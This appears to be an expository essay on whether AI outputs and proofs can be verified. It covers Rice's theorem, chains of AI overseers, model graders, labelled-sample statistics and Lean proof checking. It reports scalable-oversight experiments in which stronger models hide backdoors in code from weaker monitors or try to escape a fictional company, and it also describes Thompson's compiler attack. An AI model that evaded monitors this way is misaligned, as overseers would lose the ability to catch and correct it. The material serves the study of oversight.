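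A commenter on the post suggested a way round the client's ignorance. People can't yet verify that an AI system is aligned, but they have some ability to judge proposals for verifying it, so they could start there. The reply was to imagine the client in the sketch doing the same. She can't tell whether a drawing is any good, so she hires someone to write a plan for evaluating drawings and sets out to evaluate the plan herself. But she would need to understand lines and colours to do that, which is the knowledge she lacks, so she would do better to pick up a pencil and practise.

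The same difficulty affects anyone who asks a model to design a reader check. Suppose a mathematician can't follow a long proof and has a model write ten questions to test whether a reader model followed it. Nine of the questions are about notation, and none is about the step the whole proof depends on. To notice the omission, the mathematician would have to know which step that is. A third model could review the questions, but then the mathematician would have to judge the review.

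The obvious answer to the regress is that checking work is often much easier than producing it. Managers rely on this when they employ specialists. It was far easier to see that people had landed on the moon than to land them there. Developing a new vaccine takes rare expertise, but an ordinary clinical trial can show whether it works. The theory of weak verifiers uses factoring as an example, where one multiplication checks an answer that took a long search to find.

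In these examples, unlike in many tasks, someone who couldn't have done the work can still tell whether it succeeded. For the vaccine, this became true only after the invention of a standard way to test treatments. A commenter on Wentworth's post notes that Louis XV of France had plenty of money and status to offer for a smallpox vaccine, but nobody in his time had such a test. He could therefore have bought many useless remedies that came with persuasive explanations.

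Some AI safety research is easier to evaluate than the rest. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* expresses the most hope for research that people can evaluate through experiments and formal methods, and distinguishes it from conceptual work, which is harder to evaluate. The hope is that AI systems will do the first kind well enough to help with the second. *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that other sciences have the same trouble evaluating automated work, so companies have a commercial reason to look for solutions. But mistakes in those fields may matter less, and the solutions may come too late. Models have been poor at predicting which safety proposals experienced researchers prefer, which suggests that safety work is indeed hard to evaluate, although it doesn't show who was right.

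The client can try the evaluation plan on drawings she is able to judge, an option that deserves more weight than it gets in the outsourcing argument. If the plan approves two parallel lines as perpendicular, she can reject it without understanding how it works, because a plan that fails on easy cases is unlikely to be worth using on hard ones. The mathematician can likewise give the model a familiar proof and see whether the questions cover the crucial step.

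Passing the easy cases doesn't prove that a model can handle hard ones. It may write excellent questions about textbook proofs because it has seen hundreds of discussions of them, but poor ones about a proof nobody has discussed. The client can best protect herself by learning more, so that the cases she can judge are closer to the ones she needs help with. The advice in Wentworth's discussion is the same, in the hope that people will be able to delegate more as their own understanding improves.

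### The regress in mathematical form

Some writers have tried to use the regress to prove that nobody can verify advanced AI. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, starts from mathematics, where a proof is only as trustworthy as the person or program that checked it, and that checker needs checking too. Having a program verify itself doesn't help, because an error in it might cause it to declare itself correct. The chain typically ends with a human, whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Yampolskiy concludes that a verifier can never provide a 100% guarantee, for proofs or for AI, and calls advanced AI "unverifiable and so potentially unsafe".

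The argument depends largely on how high the standard for verification is, and by the standard it uses, ordinary arithmetic is also unverifiable. Yampolskiy accepts that further checking can provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for", and ends the paper by noting that its own argument is probably correct but not guaranteed. Most people would accept that level of assurance for a message about a file scanner.

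If all the checkers are alike, adding more of them can't provide unlimited assurance, because the new ones will miss the same faults that all the others miss. Catching those faults requires a different kind of check.

A more technical version of the argument uses Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties of what a program does, meaning which output it gives for each input, rather than properties of its code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether that program has it.

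The proof is short. Take the property of doubling every number, and suppose that someone had a perfect tester for it. Choose any program A and any input *w*, and build a new program B that does the following when it receives a number *y*:

1. It runs A on *w* and ignores the result.
2. If A finishes, it returns 2*y*.

If A eventually finishes, B doubles every number. If A runs forever, B never gets to the second step, so it doubles nothing. We could therefore use the tester's verdict on B to find out whether A ever finishes on *w*. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every A and *w*. If one could, somebody could use it to write a second program that checks whether it will itself finish and then does the opposite. So the perfect tester can't exist, and the same argument rules out a perfect tester for any other property of what programs do.

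Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies the regress argument to a tower of supervisors. The bottom system is an AGI, which has general intelligence and can rewrite its own code. A second system checks whether the AGI is safe, a third checks the second, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor weaker than the system below it can miss violations, while one strong enough to detect every violation is itself subject to Rice's theorem, so every finite tower has an unverified system at the top, however many levels it has.

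### Why one output can still be checked

Rice's theorem shows that every tester fails on some program, but not that all testers fail on the same one. Although some programs are hard to understand, anyone who can read a program consisting of the single instruction "return 2*y" can see that it doubles every number.

An infinite collection of questions is undecidable if no single procedure answers them all correctly. The term doesn't apply to one yes-or-no question about one program, because either a procedure that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gets it right. Such a procedure doesn't help find the answer, and some individual questions are beyond a given method of proof. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements that can be neither proved nor disproved within it. Whether a particular question is beyond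 a given method depends on the question. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that an exhaustive search can settle any one fixed, finite case, though it may take far too long, as it would for chess.

The tower argument needs more than this. It applies a result about all programs to each supervisor separately, as if the result showed that nobody could determine whether that particular supervisor would keep working. It also relies on a theorem about self-modification. Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a program will be safe after its next rewrite, even if it is known to be safe now, but the theorem doesn't support that conclusion.

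The paper's own example contradicts this. In it, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input. The rewrite keeps the program's answer for the input 0 and makes it run forever on every other input. The rewritten program is never safe, so anyone who knows that the original is safe can correctly predict that the rewrite will make it unsafe. The theorem shows that it is undecidable whether an arbitrary program has the same safety status before and after the rewrite. In this example, the only difficulty is determining whether the original program was safe.

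The claim that a weaker supervisor can always be fooled has a similar limit. In Gumbau Mezquita's proof, the tester checks a program only on a finite list of inputs fixed in advance, so a program that behaves well on that list and badly everywhere else will pass. A tester that drew its inputs at random after the program was finished would catch it almost immediately. Random testing is much less likely to catch a program that misbehaves on one rare input, so in that case it helps to read the code as well as run it.

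None of this applies directly to the reader model in a release check, which doesn't rewrite itself between messages. It accepts texts up to a maximum length and gives short replies, so in principle a developer could test it on every possible input. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ different inputs of just 20 tokens, far too many to test. The number of cases, much more than Rice's theorem, is why a developer can't prove by testing that a reader model will always give the right verdict.

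Users seldom need such a proof. They need to know about the message in front of them, and most messages make limited claims. "The scan finished at 9:40" describes one event, which someone can look up in a log. "The scanner will never freeze on any disk" is closer to the claims Rice's theorem covers, but even this may be easy to establish for a particular scanner. If the program has a timer that always shuts it down after ten minutes, a competent reader can see that it won't run forever.

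A verifier can also give no verdict. Rice's theorem rules out a tester that always gives a correct verdict, but it allows one that accepts a program only when it finds a proof and otherwise returns "don't know". Such a tester can be sound, but it will raise false alarms. Gumbau Mezquita discusses a scheme of this kind, in which a system must attach a proof of safety to each action. The verifier stays simple, but the system can't take some safe actions because they are too hard to prove safe. That would be a small loss for software that only has to scan files.

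### Certainty and reliability

The regress argument is correct that adding verifiers of the same kind can't produce certainty. If each model has some chance of missing a fault, any finite number of them might all miss it, and this is more likely when the models tend to make the same errors. The argument doesn't establish how likely this is, but a developer can often estimate it without using another model.

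Suppose a developer takes a random sample of 300 messages that real users received and are known to have misunderstood, and the reader model stops every one. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of stopping all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that the model misses fewer than one in a hundred messages of this kind. That may be good enough for reports about a file scanner but far from adequate for instructions about a drug dose.

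A sceptic can still object that the users may have been careless, that next month's messages may be different or that the company may have updated the reader model since the test. These are better objections than a general demand for another verifier, because the developer can address them by interviewing some of the users, drawing a new sample or running the test again.

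## Chains of checkers and the points where checking stops

Fresh samples and repeated tests can measure how reliable one reader model is. Some researchers hope instead to build a chain in which people check a modest AI system, that system checks a stronger one, and the stronger one, once people trust it, checks a system stronger still. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often such a chain would succeed.

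They model each link as a game between a weaker overseer, the "Guard", and a stronger system, the "Houdini", which tries to get something past it. Players have ratings on the Elo scale from chess. If the Guard's rating is *E*_G and the Houdini's is *E*_H, the Guard wins with probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400))

Equally rated players each win half the time. Against a Houdini rated 400 points higher, the Guard wins one game in eleven.

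A model has separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini in each game. Engels and colleagues compare these with its general ability, measured by Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They assume a rating stays flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line with ability, and levels off once there is nothing left to learn, as in noughts and crosses. The slopes of the Guard and Houdini lines determine whether extra ability helps the overseer or its opponent more.

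The researchers ran four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret killer. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge who can't see the source text. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a working program and the Guard inspects the code. In Wargames, a role-play, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it.

| Game | Estimated success when the target is 400 points more able than the first Guard | Who gained more from extra ability |
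|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | Guard |
| Debate | 51.7% | Guard (the judge) |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Houdini |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Guard |

Debate has the highest figure of the four, 51.7%, but it is the least encouraging. A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so this is hardly any oversight. In the other games, random players almost never win.

### How many steps to take

These estimates already assume the best number of steps for each game. Every link has to hold, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of each link's chance of holding. Smaller steps make each link more likely to hold but add more links.

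Suppose the target system is 800 points more able than the first Guard, and each point of ability adds one point to a player's rating, whether it plays as Guard or Houdini. The best number of steps then depends on how a Guard does against a Houdini of equal ability. The table compares two games, one where the Guard has a 400-point advantage at equal ability and one where it has none.

| Steps | Each link holds (400-point advantage) | Whole chain holds (400-point advantage) | Whole chain holds (no advantage) |
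|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 86% | 23% | under 0.01% |

With the advantage, four steps are best, but the chain still fails two times in three. Without it, every extra step makes failure more likely. A chain therefore helps only where catching a fault is easier than hiding one, which depends on the task. In the three games where Guards gained more from ability, the best number of steps grew with the gap between the first Guard and the target. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for a middle range of gaps, and one step was best for larger gaps.

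Engels and colleagues simulated single links and multiplied the results instead of running a whole chain, which assumes that a failure at one link doesn't affect the next. Models share many errors, so a fault that escapes the first overseer may well escape the second. A deceptive system that passed one check would also become the overseer in the next, with no reason to do the job properly. However, the Houdinis in these games were deceptive only because they were instructed to be.

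The Wargames figure also depends on a judge that nobody checked, another model called Gemini 2.0 Flash, which narrated each game and decided whether the AI system had escaped. Its narration had recurring elements, such as a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma who appeared in 12% of the transcripts. The success rates come from models from 2025 and earlier and probably don't carry over to current ones, but the trade-off between the size and the number of steps doesn't depend on which models play.

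### Models that grade checking methods

Another way to add a layer is to have models judge the checking methods themselves. In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) wrote a procedure for sorting any verification method into one of six levels, and gave it to four fresh copies of a language model that hadn't seen Yin's own answers. Each copy classified about 50 methods. Yin measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

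Pairs of copies agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.77 to 0.84, but agreement between a model and Yin was much lower, at 0.43 to 0.55. The models had mostly converged on a reading of the procedure that differed from Yin's. A developer who saw only the agreement between copies could easily conclude that the models had applied the procedure as intended. Yin could be the one who misapplied it, and no other person has yet tried to apply it. Yin accepts that agreement among models shows only that the procedure is repeatable.

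A reliable checker can also make a system worse. Yin built a program in which a language model split a mathematics problem into parts, an algebra package checked the parts, and the model combined them. The checker had passed all 42 of its own tests. On 20 problems, the full system got 16, 15 and 13 right in three runs, while the language model working alone got all 20 right every time. Much of the trouble came from the model giving the checker the wrong subproblem or changing the answer after the last check. These results show that testing a checker by itself is not enough, but they can't show that checking never helps, because the problems were easy and the model working alone had no room to improve.

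### Three hundred faulty messages

A sample that people have labelled gives a chain somewhere to end. In the earlier example, a reader model stopped all 300 messages in a random sample of ones that users had misunderstood. If the model misses a share *p* of such messages, the chance that it misses none of *n* independent ones is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest miss rate that still has a 5% chance of producing such a clean result is:

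*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

If there are no misses in 300 messages, the upper limit on the miss rate is 0.99% at 95% confidence. With 30 messages the limit would be 9.5%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single miss among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

Collecting the sample takes more time than its size suggests, because every message in it has to be faulty. If 5% of a system's messages are unclear, people must review about 6,000 to find 300, which takes 500 hours at five minutes each.

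The calculation also does not measure false alarms. A reader model that rejected every message would miss none of the 300, so the developer needs a second sample, one made up of clear messages.

The labels also have to be right. Suppose users fail to notice 10% of their own misunderstandings, and the reader model misses all of these too. These misunderstandings never enter the sample, so the developer still sees a score of 300 out of 300, but the true miss rate could be almost 11%. Asking users what a message told them to do finds more of these cases than waiting for complaints.

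If 200 of the messages came from one long session and used the same private codename, they are not independent and amount to little more than a single test. Reusing the sample can also make a reader model look better than it is. If a developer tries 20 versions, each with a true miss rate of 1%, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them stops all 300 messages, provided their misses are independent. That version would look better than the others only by luck, so it needs a new sample, as does any version that the developer has adjusted after looking at its mistakes.

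Even with good labels, a new writer model may be unclear in new ways that nothing in the old sample would reveal.

### Fixed rules and running programs

Ordinary software can settle some questions without labelled samples, such as whether a quoted sentence appears in the cited document or whether a scan finishes. Yin's six levels classify checks by where the standard comes from and what a pass guarantees. They are one author's proposal, but they show how much the meaning of "verified" can vary. The examples below apply the levels to the file scanner, except the level 4 example, which is Yin's.

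| Level | Source of the standard | What a pass guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A language model's own declaration | Nothing | A model reports that the scanner works |
| 1 | A fixed rule drawn from the request or the code | The output fits the rule | The report names the disk in the request |
| 2 | An independent answer, measurement or result | The proposed answer is correct | Someone runs the scanner and it finishes |
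| 3 | A formal system that can settle one property | No case of that property is missing | A proof that a timer always stops the program |
| 4 | A formal system for a whole class of properties | The same, across the class | Rust's built-in check for certain memory errors |
| 5 | A universal verifier | Everything | None, because it is impossible |

A second language model's approval counts as level 0, however capable the model is, because its errors are related to those of the model it checks. On this scale, a reader model's verdict provides no guarantee until someone compares it with people's results. Yin adds that the levels don't measure accuracy, since a level 0 check may be right nearly all the time and a level 3 check can prove the wrong property.

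Level 3 catches omissions that level 2 misses. In one of Yin's problems, the correct answers were 0 and 2, but the model proposed only 2. Substituting 2 into the problem confirms that it is correct but can't reveal that 0 is missing. The algebra package can find the missing answer by solving the whole equation and comparing its answers with the model's. Yin calls this property *completeness*, though in proof systems the word means that the verifier accepts correct outputs.

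Messages can have the same defect. The scanner report, for example, left out the untested network drives. Checking each sentence won't reveal the omission, and no algebra package can list everything a user needed to know.

Running a program shows only what it does on the inputs someone tried. In the Backdoor Code game, a hidden flaw counted as a success only if the altered program still passed all its original tests, gave a wrong output on an input the Houdini had chosen, and got past the Guard. Anyone who relied on the original tests alone would have accepted such a program.

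Simple rules can catch things that people overlook. Yin used one to flag medical diagnoses that a model had made without enough evidence, such as a confident diagnosis with no laboratory results. After some adjustment, the rule flagged all three such cases without a false alarm, including one that a human reviewer had marked as correct. The test used very few cases, all fictional, and the rule's only medical content was a list of fields that had to be filled in.

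A formal system can't determine whether an engineer will understand a message, so by Yin's logic a check on understanding can reach level 2 at most. It would reach that level by measuring what engineers do after reading the message.

### What Lean certified

Mathematics has a much firmer place to stop. Lean's *kernel* is the small part of the system that decides whether to accept a proof. Every step has to follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, as "the street is wet" follows from "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the street is wet". The kernel can check a proof without information about who wrote it or why it works. A longer proof therefore takes more computing time to check, but accepting it requires no more trust.

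The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026 put this to an extreme test. At 40 lines a page, its 17 million lines would fill 425,000 pages. Eight days earlier, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, had set out four questions to ask about any such proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities used them as their criteria:

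1. Is the Lean statement the one that mathematicians mean?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement rather than a different one?
4. Do proof checkers accept the proof?

Software could answer the last three. By the evening of the release, Sutherland (2026) had reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independent checker called nanoda accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, did so in just over three. Older versions of con-leche and its sister program con-ron didn't support a kind of definition used in the proof, so they correctly neither accepted nor rejected it.

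Sutherland ran these checks with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so one copy of Claude helped to check another's work. This matters less than it would in a reader check, because the verdict came from the proof checkers. Sutherland also published the files and commands, so anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the checks. The certification the next day covered all four criteria. A 76,000-line version, less than half a per cent of the original length, appeared on 25 November, and computer checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it too.

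Only people could answer the first question, by reading the statement. This was fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement takes a couple of lines and uses definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, which experts had examined long before the proof existed.

A small error in a formal statement can make it false. Fermat's last theorem states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Xena gives a version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version. An error that makes a hard statement trivial is more dangerous, because Lean will accept the proof.

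Statements can also be too long for anyone to read with confidence. At the time of the post, a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom had proved the classification of finite simple groups, a vast catalogue of symmetries, using about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Xena had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the most exotic groups. With a proof checker, people have to check the statement instead of the proof, which saves the most work when the statement is short.

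Lean code may also prove less than the accompanying paper claims. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 machine-written mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might have assumed so.

### The software underneath

A proof checker is itself a program, and other programs translate it and run it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in a 1984 lecture why reading a program's code may not be enough to trust it. Programmers write source code, and a *compiler* translates it into instructions that a computer can run. An attacker could proceed as follows:

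1. Change the compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program.
2. Change it again so that it adds both changes whenever it compiles a new copy of itself.
3. Compile this version, then delete both changes from the source code.

The source code is now clean, but compiling it with the doctored compiler produces another doctored compiler. Reading the source would not reveal the password.

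DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, apply the argument to Lean. Someone who accepts a proof because Lean accepted it must also trust Lean's kernel, the compiler that built the kernel and the operating system it runs on. DeMillo and Lipton conclude that Lean does not end the regress. They direct the argument at OpenAI's October release, but it would also apply to the Riemann proof.

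DeMillo and Lipton's best evidence is a false proof that Lean accepted. The Collatz conjecture is that repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd, always reaches 1 eventually. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", written with AI assistance, that passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda. DeMillo and Lipton attribute this to blind spots that the two checkers shared.

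Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), gives a different explanation in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. He writes that the two programs had unrelated bugs. The kernel failed to check one part of a definition. Nanoda checked that part but failed to verify a name elsewhere, and the proof used an expression that both programs accepted as a result. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported Lean's, so an up-to-date copy should have rejected the proof. Lean's developers fixed the kernel an hour after receiving the report.

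A third checker, lean4lean, did share the kernel's bug, because its developer had copied that part of the design. So DeMillo and Lipton are right that checkers can fail together, although they chose the wrong example. An independently written checker is more useful than a copy for the same reason a reader model from another family is more useful than a second copy of the writer.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) questions the practical value of independent checkers. Its author knows of no case in which one caught a false proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted, and compares the extra checker to a spare car that breaks down along with the first. However, Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people had found very few such kernel bugs before 2026, when AI models became good at looking for them. Independent checkers therefore had little chance to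 show their value.

Breitner responded by building con-leche, a checker written in Lean that comes with a proof of its soundness. Claude wrote most of the program and its proof under Breitner's supervision. The proof shows that con-leche can never accept a false theorem, as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. This rules out programming mistakes like those behind the Collatz affair, but not errors caused by a faulty compiler.

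De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust to guard against faulty or doctored compilers. A separate tool then helped to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same procedure. Because the two programs depend on different compilers, an accidental fault is very unlikely to appear in both, and an attacker using Thompson's method would have to doctor both compilers.

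This arrangement is arguably circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound, and con-leche now rechecks proofs that the kernel has accepted. But a kernel bug alone would not get a false theorem past both programs. The bug would have to let through a mistaken proof of con-leche's soundness, con-leche would have to contain a real flaw, and the false theorem would have to exploit both that flaw and one in the kernel. For the theorem to pass Nanoda and the other checkers too, they would need matching flaws. Breitner counts 36 checkers in a public collection that tests them against one another.

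Thompson's argument therefore shows that some trust is always required. Accepting the Riemann proof still means trusting ordinary set theory and a short statement that experts have read, and trusting that several separately written programs did not all fail in the same way. Mathematicians have long relied on weaker guarantees, since a few referees can miss the same gap in a paper.

### Who understood the proof

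None of the checkers can explain why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released only a four-page note apart from the Lean code. Those who certified the proof end their statement by saying they look forward to work that will explain the proof's new ideas.

Length is only part of the difficulty. A determined specialist could read the 76,000-line version, which would fill about 1,900 pages, but might follow every valid step without seeing the idea behind them. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) describes a much shorter case. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Fable helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra. A brief calculation is enough to verify it, yet the mathematician Terence Tao thought the construction looked like a "massive miracle" and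 wrote a separate account to make sense of it.

Tao has also said that when nobody does that work, people who obtained a result by prompting a model can't answer questions about it or give talks, and fewer seminars and collaborations follow. Grant Sanderson, who makes videos explaining mathematics, said that "every AI-generated proof is born an unsolved exposition problem".

DeMillo and Lipton argue that an unreadable proof fails to function as a proof at all. A checker's approval, they write, conveys a single bit of information, either verified or not verified. They underrate that bit. Many theorems begin with "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and a verified proof of the hypothesis would establish them all, whether or not anyone could follow it. But they are right that mathematicians would still lack something, because a certificate doesn't show them the proof's methods, which they might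 want to use on other problems.

An explanation in ordinary language needs its own checks, because the certificate covers only the Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, describe a case where the two differ. OpenAI had announced a proof about the equations of fluid flow, with a written argument and a Lean version. The Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, so Lean's acceptance gave no assurance about the argument that people would read. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. Like Rice's theorem, this result concerns the general case, so someone might still be able to translate a particular paper faithfully.

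Translating a formal proof into prose could also introduce errors. If a model turned the Riemann proof into a readable paper, the paper might contain a clear and appealing argument that doesn't work, even though the theorem is true and the certificate valid. Specialists would have to check the paper's reasoning, or someone would have to translate it back into Lean step by step.

Choosing a test of whether people understand it is harder. DeMillo and Lipton suggest that developers pick one theorem and send someone to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society to explain it and take questions. Like STOC's author videos, this would mainly test the speaker. A more direct test would be to have mathematicians who had read the explanation apply its main idea to a problem it doesn't discuss, and compare their results with those of similar mathematicians who hadn't read it.

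A reader model could screen early drafts for undefined terms or missing steps. Its verdict would predict whether mathematicians would understand a draft, and only mathematicians' own results could confirm that prediction. An explanation that works for one reader may fail for another, whereas Con-leche's verdict on the Lean code is the same whoever runs it.

A test of understanding also gives weaker evidence than a proof checker, because it can reach only a sample of readers, while a proof checker examines every step. If ten number theorists read an explanation of the Riemann proof and all ten could then use its main idea, the failure rate among similar readers could still be as high as 26%, by the same calculation as for the 300 messages. Graduate students know less, so they would need a separate test.
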